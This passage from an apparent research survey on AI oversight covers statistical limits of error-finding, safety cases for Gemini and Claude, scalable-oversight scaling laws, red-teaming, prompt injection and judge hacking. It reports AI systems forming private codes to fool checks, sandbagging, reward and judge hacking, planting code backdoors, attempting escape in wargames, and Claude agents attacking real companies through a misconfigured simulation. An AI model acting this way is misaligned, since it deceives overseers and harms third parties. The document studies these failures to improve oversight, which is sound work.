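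Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. For a publicly released verbaliser, only about 2% of specific claims made a detectable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but the reconstruction score mostly reflected the text's general subject. In a toy setting where the right description was known, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only the paired reconstructor could use. A separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes because it could not decode them.

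The proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study. It adds small predictors during training so that the model will store chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. A newly trained, independent probe can then check an explanation's claims about those facts against the model's activations. On a small language model, the probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto then edited explanations to make false claims while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The probe still scored 0.95 with RECAP, but fell to 0.51 without it.

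The probe checks a justification for faults, however convincing the text sounds. It can check only the facts that developers chose in advance, which in this experiment concerned particular words in a text. Checking a claim about a model's intentions would need reliable training labels for intentions, which are much harder to obtain. Probes also go out of date when the model is trained further. In Dingeto's toy models, 1,500 more training steps reduced the probes' accuracy to near chance, although mapping the new activations to the old ones restored it without new labels.

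## What can be concluded when no error is found

Suppose the reviewer attacks a corrected version of the payment patch for a day and nothing breaks. The patch may be sound, or the reviewer may not have tried the right attack. This ambiguity is the most serious objection to error-seeking oversight, because most searches of a good system will find nothing and the overseer must still decide whether to approve it.

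### How far silence lowers the risk

Let p be the share of patches that are faulty, r the recall of the search, and f its false alarm rate. The search stays silent on a faulty patch with probability 1 − r and on a correct one with probability 1 − f. Among all patches, a share p(1 − r) are therefore faulty and raise no alarm, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) are correct and raise no alarm. The chance that a patch is faulty, given that the search found nothing, is the first share divided by the sum of both:

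P(error | no alarm) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Take 1,000 patches, with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05.

| | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches with no alarm (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| Correct patches with no alarm (of 900) | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a patch with no alarm is faulty | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Finding no error in the good search cuts the risk from 10% to 2.3%, while finding none in the poor search barely changes it. If recall were only 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, finding no error would leave the risk at exactly 10%.

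The difference can determine whether the shop should use the patch. If a sound patch is worth $2,000 to the shop and a faulty one costs it $50,000, using the patch pays off on average only when the probability of a fault is below about 3.8%. The reviewer should therefore accept the patch after the good search and reject it after the poor one, even though neither search found a fault.

The result also depends on p. If half the patches were faulty, the good search would still leave a 17% risk, whereas if only one in 100 were faulty, the poor search would leave less than 1%. The overseer has to estimate p from something other than the search, such as how many earlier patches turned out to be faulty.

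A second search helps if it misses different faults from the first. Two independent searches with 80% recall would bring the risk down to about 0.5%, but running the same search twice would leave it at 2.3% if it missed the same faults both times. According to *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines different kinds of search: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

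Different searches can all miss the same problem if they examine the same records. Anthropic's scan of transcripts from its hacking tests at first missed the fourth break-in. The AI agent that gathered the transcripts had overlooked the group containing it, so reading the others more carefully would not have helped.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model completes n test tasks without failing. If its true failure rate is q and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed more often would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time.

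A company willing to tolerate one bad patch in 500 needs 1,500 patches in a row with no fault found, assuming its reviewers would have noticed every fault. If they notice only a share r of faults, the upper bound on the fault rate after n such patches rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). At 70% recall, the company needs about 2,140 patches.

The rule applies only if each test is an independent draw from the work the system will do, and this is often not the case. For example, 3,000 questions written from 30 templates may be worth little more than 30 independent tests, which would support an upper bound of only 10% on the error rate. Developers who train a model on the tests it failed and then rerun them will also get a clean record, but that record is little evidence of how the model performs on other tasks. Deliberately difficult tests may justify more confidence than the rule gives, but only if somebody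 can argue that they are harder than real use in the ways that matter.

Conditions can also change after the tests, when a model gets new tools or people use it for new purposes. During the tests, they can differ from what the testers believe. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Attacks that would have been harmless in the simulation reached real companies.

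Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because increasing n doesn't help if the model recognises the additional tests too.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even when the rule of three holds, it gives a weak bound for a widely used model. Three thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test set by replacing each test's yes-or-no result with a probability. A question that the model refused to answer in a test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and they call this rate the question's elicitation probability.

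The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to rise in a regular way as the number of questions, n, grows. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with log n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

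The following invented figures follow such a line, on which −log p halves each time n increases tenfold.

| Number of questions | −log p for the riskiest question | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 questions will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about one in every seven times it is asked.

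The researchers tested the method with questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To measure tiny probabilities with little computation, they mostly calculated how likely the model was to write one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

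A tenfold error could easily change a release decision, but the forecast is still much more informative than a report of no failures in 900 tests. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and an attacker who adapts to the model will deliberately ask questions that don't. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The method also requires someone to specify the harmful behaviour in advance.

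Small risks can also add up across many questions, even when no single question is dangerous. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports questions for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper instead uses importance sampling, which takes answers from a deliberately unsafe model and corrects for the difference between that model and the target model. If the unsafe model writes a certain harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the target, each occurrence counts as one five-thousandth. It is hard to make the unsafe model produce the same kinds of harm as the target. If the target has a way of failing that the unsafe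 model lacks, the estimate will be too low, and this error will not be visible in the samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the target. Its method pauses partway through many answers and devotes more of the remaining samples to the beginnings that seem most likely to end badly. If it continues one such beginning in 100 different ways, each continuation can count for a hundredth, so the extra samples don't inflate the estimate. These methods measure the probability of one rare event, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that combining the two could make the forecasts more precise.

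### Planting errors to measure recall

All of these calculations need an estimate of what share of failures the search would recognise. One way to get it is to plant known errors and count how many the search finds, as the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the early 1970s. Suppose a team plants 50 bugs in a program, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them finds 30 of them, along with 12 bugs that were already there. Recall on the planted bugs is 60%. If recall is the same for the original bugs, the program had about 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them, and about eight remain.

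The assumption of equal recall is doubtful. If the reviewer finds natural bugs only half as often as planted ones, the 12 found are 30% of the total, and 28 remain. Planted errors reflect a person's or a model's idea of what a mistake looks like, and a small change to sound work may stand out from the surrounding work. Natural errors have often already passed the author's own checks. If an AI system was trained on an overseer's verdicts, the training has also selected for errors the overseer misses. A critic built from the same model as the proposer may share the misunderstanding that caused the error.

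Testers can make planted errors harder to find, as OpenAI's contractors did by keeping only bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, but planted errors will match natural ones in difficulty only by luck. A search that finds nearly all the planted errors may therefore still be poor at finding natural ones, though a search that misses many planted errors is probably weak.

Natural errors that are already known can also help test how well a search works. Anthropic's later, wider search found all four of its known incidents again. This is encouraging, but a search with a recall of only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time. The designers also knew about these incidents beforehand, so the search may be better at finding incidents like them than at finding others.

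A recall test should also include sound work, because a checker that objects to everything will find every planted error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes pairing each flawed case with a verified version and demonstrates this on a chemistry experiment. The free version of ChatGPT assessed one sound laboratory result and five altered ones. When asked only to evaluate the results, it found three of the five planted errors. It found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant had noticed something wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about the sound result, though it calculated the yield correctly.

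Five cases are too few to establish recall, since finding three errors out of five is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 15% to 95%. The design does show how easily a tester could overstate recall. The second message revealed that there was an error, which an overseer doing routine work won't know. Recall in this experiment was 100% with that hint and 60% without it.

### The argument a release still needs

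An overseer who accepts a system after finding no errors is assuming that the search had high enough recall, that the tests were representative, and that any remaining faults are tolerable. The clean result alone doesn't establish any of these. Popper's asymmetry allows an overseer to reject a system after one failure, but deciding to use the system requires positive reasons.

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe, so that others can examine them. It divides the overall claim of safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and other dangerous industries have long written such arguments. Safety cases are a form of justification-based oversight, and a familiar weakness is that the party seeking approval usually writes them.

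Buhl and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes to train the agent through debate and argues for its safety from four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
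3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The agent's work can tolerate some errors.

The debates search for errors, but a record of debates in which nobody exposed a lie would support the second claim only if lies could usually be exposed, and obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt that they can. Training also has to explore enough strategies, or the agent might keep a dishonest habit that was never penalised in the game. The fourth claim makes "mostly honest" sufficient. One false result among thousands may do little harm to a research programme that repeats important experiments, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a task where a single lie could be catastrophic.

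Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, brings the search for faults into the safety case itself. The author lists every reason to doubt a claim, called a defeater, and tries to remove each one with evidence or further argument. Defeaters can attack the claim, the evidence, or the step between them. For the claim that the payment patch never charges a customer twice, they might include these:

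| What the doubt attacks | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Two servers may both charge the same payment | A test that sends one payment to both servers at once |
| The evidence | The simulated bank may fail to record some charges | A comparison with a real bank's records |
| The step from evidence to claim | The tests may not repeat requests the way browsers do | A replay of real customers' requests |

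Confidence grows as the author removes defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues express it as the number removed out of the number identified, such as 2|3, which is not a probability. This count treats minor and fatal defeaters equally and omits any that nobody thought of. An author who has removed every defeater on the list still has to ask whether the list is complete, which is the original problem applied to arguments instead of programs. The advantage is that outsiders can see the list and add to it.

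### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Gemini had done poorly on tests of these abilities. The safety case therefore rests on having searched for dangerous abilities and not found them.

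Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system in the case was not safe to deploy. They questioned the first step by pointing to disasters that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. Both were accidents, not direct examples of an employee evading oversight, and the Knight Capital loss was below the billion dollars that the reviewers counted as severe. But they show that one bad change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage, and a deliberate change could presumably do the same.

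To judge the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The formula for silence uses the same ratio. With f = 0.05, finding nothing is 4.75 times as likely for a correct patch as for a faulty one when recall is 80%, but only 1.2 times as likely when recall is 20%. The reviewers didn't quantify their judgements because they thought any figures would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

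The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and that the description of the system left out what tools and memory it would have. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small research team or throughout a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers also noted that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that are missing according to the safety case. They recommend specifying in a safety case what observation would invalidate it.

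The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be too demanding for an exploratory paper. Their criticism of the evidence holds either way, and they could make it only because DeepMind had published an argument explicit enough to dispute.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. The companies do report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

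### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It mainly disagreed about the recall of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

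METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence avoids some problems of artificial tests, since it comes from real conditions. However, it covers only incidents that somebody would have noticed, and Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument from eight main claims. One is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally would be very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Other claims concern the safeguards that would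 limit harm from a misaligned model. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

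The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could check the reasoning but did not repeat the tests behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. METR says its conclusions did not change before publication.

METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is therefore only a limited endorsement of the methods. If an assessment would probably have reported low risk even when the risk was high, its report of low risk is weak evidence. The models' limited capability is a separate reason for confidence, and a good one for now, but it will stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

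## Measuring oversight as the capability gap grows

If a system is safe mainly because it can't yet do serious harm, its developer needs to know which oversight methods will still work on a more capable successor. A test with one judge and one model can't show this, so researchers have to repeat it with a weaker judge, a stronger model, or both.

Saying that one oversight method scales better than another can mean that it is more accurate at a given capability gap, loses accuracy more slowly as the gap widens, or stays more accurate when a model trains against it. Suppose method A gives the right verdict 90% of the time when the overseer is nearly as capable as the system and 60% when it is far behind, while method B scores 75% and 70%. A is better for a company checking today's patches, and B is better for one planning for much stronger models. These figures are of little use if the company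 also uses the verdicts as rewards, because a model could learn to fool either method. Monitors of written reasoning have already become less effective in one case, doing worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor.

### Ratings for overseers and evaders

To measure the decline, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

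P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

O is the overseer's rating and S is the evading system's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

In every game, each model has one rating as overseer and one as evader. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted curves relating skill in each role to this general rating. They expected skill to stay flat among models too weak to play, rise in a straight line as the general rating increases, and level off once models play perfectly. Models followed this pattern in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, the researchers kept only the parts of the curve that the data supported.

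They also calculated how well a weak overseer could supervise a strong system through a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one. Suppose an overseer beats an evader of equal general ability 91% of the time, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a system 800 points above it, the overseer alone would win only 9% of the time. Three intermediate models would split the gap into four steps of 200 points, each with a 76% chance of success. All four have to succeed, which happens 33% of the time. Adding more steps would lower this figure, because each is another chance to fail. If the evader has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although in practice an error at one step could affect the next.

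The table gives the predicted success rate in each game for a 400-point gap in general rating, using the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two answers after reading a debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Overseer | 13.5% |
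| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malfunction | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

These figures are extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart.

### Whether Debate's lead favours justification

The overseer weighs arguments in Debate and searches for a fault in Backdoor Code. The two games are too different to show that justification works better than error detection, although the difference between 51.7% in Debate and 10.0% in Backdoor Code seems to favour it.

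Engels and colleagues point out that Debate's predicted success levels off near 50% because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. They expect random players to almost never win the other games. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time, and equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, accepts 51.7% of correct answers and 48.3% of wrong ones, so rewards based on the judge's verdicts would barely favour correct answers.

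In Backdoor Code, the evader wins by writing a program that passes its original tests, malfunctions on an input of the evader's choice, and escapes the overseer's notice. More capable models won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable models. Even the strongest evaders barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the predicted 10% success rate for overseers depends heavily on extending the fitted lines.

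In the procedure as described, the overseer sees only programs with working backdoors, so it could win every time by flagging every program. The game therefore measures recall but not false alarms. A judge in Debate, by contrast, gains nothing by always giving the same verdict.

Debate isn't a pure test of justification either, because each debater also attacks the other's case. More capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge, which would make sense if debaters improve at attack as well as defence. The main result comes from 20 questions about common misconceptions. On another set of questions, even the judges' ratings hardly rose with general ability. All the judges were AI models, and human overseers may differ, since people gave better verdicts after reading debates that didn't help weaker AI models.

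A fairer comparison would apply both approaches to the same outputs. Some experiments have done this by giving judges either a defence or a critique of the same answer, but only for a few pairs of models.

### How much a system gains by telling the truth

Judge accuracy can also mislead, since a judge who simply defers to a usually truthful system will score well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure that gives no credit for this deference.

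It compares how well a system does by arguing for the truth and by arguing for a falsehood:

advantage of truth = log(judge's belief in a true answer) − log(judge's belief in a false answer).

The system argues for its answer whether the answer is true or false. If the judge gives a true answer an 80% chance of being right and a false one 60%, the advantage is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the advantage is zero.

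In a small experiment, five AI agents argued about 100 grade-school maths problems before a single judge, GPT-4o mini. Some agents had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate gave truth the largest advantage, and this advantage grew as the agents became better at convincing the judge. In consultancy, where the judge could question a single agent, the advantage showed no clear trend and was smaller than when the judge answered alone. This suggests that debate scales better than consultancy. But the advantage also grew when the judge read one argument and could not ask questions, so the trend can occur without an opponent.

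### Red teams weaker than their targets

Red teaming gives more direct evidence about searching for faults across a capability gap. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker.

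Their median curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where p is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. The gap is the attacker's test score minus the target's, after converting each score s to log(s / (1 − s)). An attacker that matches its target succeeds about 31% of the time. If the attacker scores 73% on the test and the target 50%, the success rate rises to 72%. With the scores reversed, it falls to 8%.

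Four early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers, which suggests that heavy safety training can outweigh a gap in capability. Some of these models were also known for refusing harmless requests, and later Llama models followed the usual trend.

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. Their forecast represents a person by a fixed test score of 89.8%. This is a crude measure of skill at finding faults, because people learn from each weakness they find and because, among the models, social science scores predicted an attacker's success better than science and engineering scores did.

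A falling success rate is also ambiguous, because the target may have fewer faults or the attacker may be finding a smaller share of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these explanations by testing attackers of different strengths against the same targets. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The team at Google DeepMind used 100 scenarios in which the hidden instruction called for a harmless action unrelated to the agent's task. They counted a target as resisting if none of the first 150 attempts worked.

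| Attacker | Average resistance of seven targets | Resistance of Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.1% | 87% |

An overseer with only the three weaker attackers would have seen no failures by Gemini 4 Argon. By the rule of three, 100 clean scenarios would have suggested a failure rate below 3%. An equally capable attacker found failures in 13 of the 100, and in 34 when it could make up to 320 attempts. The faults were there all along, and the weaker searches had too little recall to find them. (The researchers had switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and external defences, so these rates don't describe Google's products.)

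More searching can make up for some lack of skill. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers succeed more often when they can query the target more times. But the three weaker attackers had up to 150 attempts in each scenario and still found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon.

A capable target model isn't necessarily robust to attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, three capable models with downloadable weights resisted even the weakest attacker in fewer than 10% of scenarios. Studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites one study in which models trained on human feedback became harder to red team as they grew, and another that found no relation between size and resistance to attack.

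### What makes a judge easier to hack

The capability gap might matter more under training pressure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. When the DeepMind team weakened its judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster. But weakening a judge also makes it less accurate, so the experiment can't show whether the wider gap or the judge's lower accuracy was responsible.

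Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate the two with small models and grade-school maths. The models learned from the verdicts of fixed judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table covers the runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. AUROC measures how well each judge told correct answers from wrong ones before training. The next column shows how far the judge's false acceptance rate rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

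| Judge (billions of parameters) | AUROC | Rise in false acceptances | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 0.759 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.740 | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.762 | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.844 | 82% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 0.829 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.842 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.885 | 37% | 33% |

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. The best judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

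Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, the depth of hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's accuracy and −0.30 with the gap. Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero, but Wang could not establish that the two differ from each other. One planned comparison counts against the gap as the explanation. In it, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against the 3-billion Qwen judge, and a 1.5-billion model trained against the 7-billion one. The judge's lead was larger in the first pair, yet hacking there reached the chosen threshold 3.5 times sooner and went deeper.

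In the runs that changed only the trained model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fooled each of four judges about as deeply as the smaller model did, or less deeply. However, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and the one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model it was judging. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about clearly weaker judges, the case the DeepMind team had in mind.

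The two views may also be more compatible than they look. All four judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, AUROC was 0.762 on the smaller model's answers and 0.697 on the larger model's. A judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it judges, and a widening gap could promote hacking by lowering that accuracy. A developer should measure a judge on answers from the model it will oversee. The judge's size is a poor substitute for this measurement, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85% in how deeply the same model fooled them.

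Rewards from these judges produced no detectable gain in accuracy on the test problems in any combination, whereas rewarding the 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

### Critics with the same blind spots

An overseer can use a critic as capable as the overseen system and check only the critic's objections. This doesn't fully close the capability gap, because the critic can't object to a mistake that it would also make. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions wrongly, and a critic would answer 10 of the 100 wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, the critic shares about two of the model's mistakes and can catch up to about 18. If all 10 of the critic's errors are among the model's 20, it can catch only 10. The critic is 90% accurate in both cases, but its maximum recall drops from about 90% to 50%.

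Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a score of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

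Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, although it was weaker among larger judges.

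A comparison of 130 models, each matched with models of similar ability from other developers, found that more capable models had more overlap in their mistakes. If this continues, critics could catch a smaller share of errors even while they keep pace with the systems they oversee. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2025, and it doesn't establish why the overlap grows.

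Differences between models can also make a weak supervisor more useful. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters already trained on the task. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and outperformed their supervisors. They gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

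Later results suggest that using a critic from another model family helps, but doesn't guarantee independent errors. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did. The finance study by Zhang and colleagues also found that models from two developers shared many more errors than expected by chance.

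Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini 4 Argon with attacker models from other developers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 found failures in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 1% or less for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may be due more to their skill than to their coming from a different developer, since both score higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a hacking benchmark, and a DeepSeek model with a score close to Gemini 3.8 Flash's found no failures.

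Many debate experiments don't test for shared blind spots. In the DeepMind team's training runs, the judge was similar in design and training data to the model that played both proposer and critic, so a shared misconception would have gone unchallenged. Running a program or checking a formal proof avoids this problem. Where no such check exists, an overseer can measure what fraction of the overseen model's known mistakes the critic catches, instead of assuming that a critic from a different developer has different blind spots.
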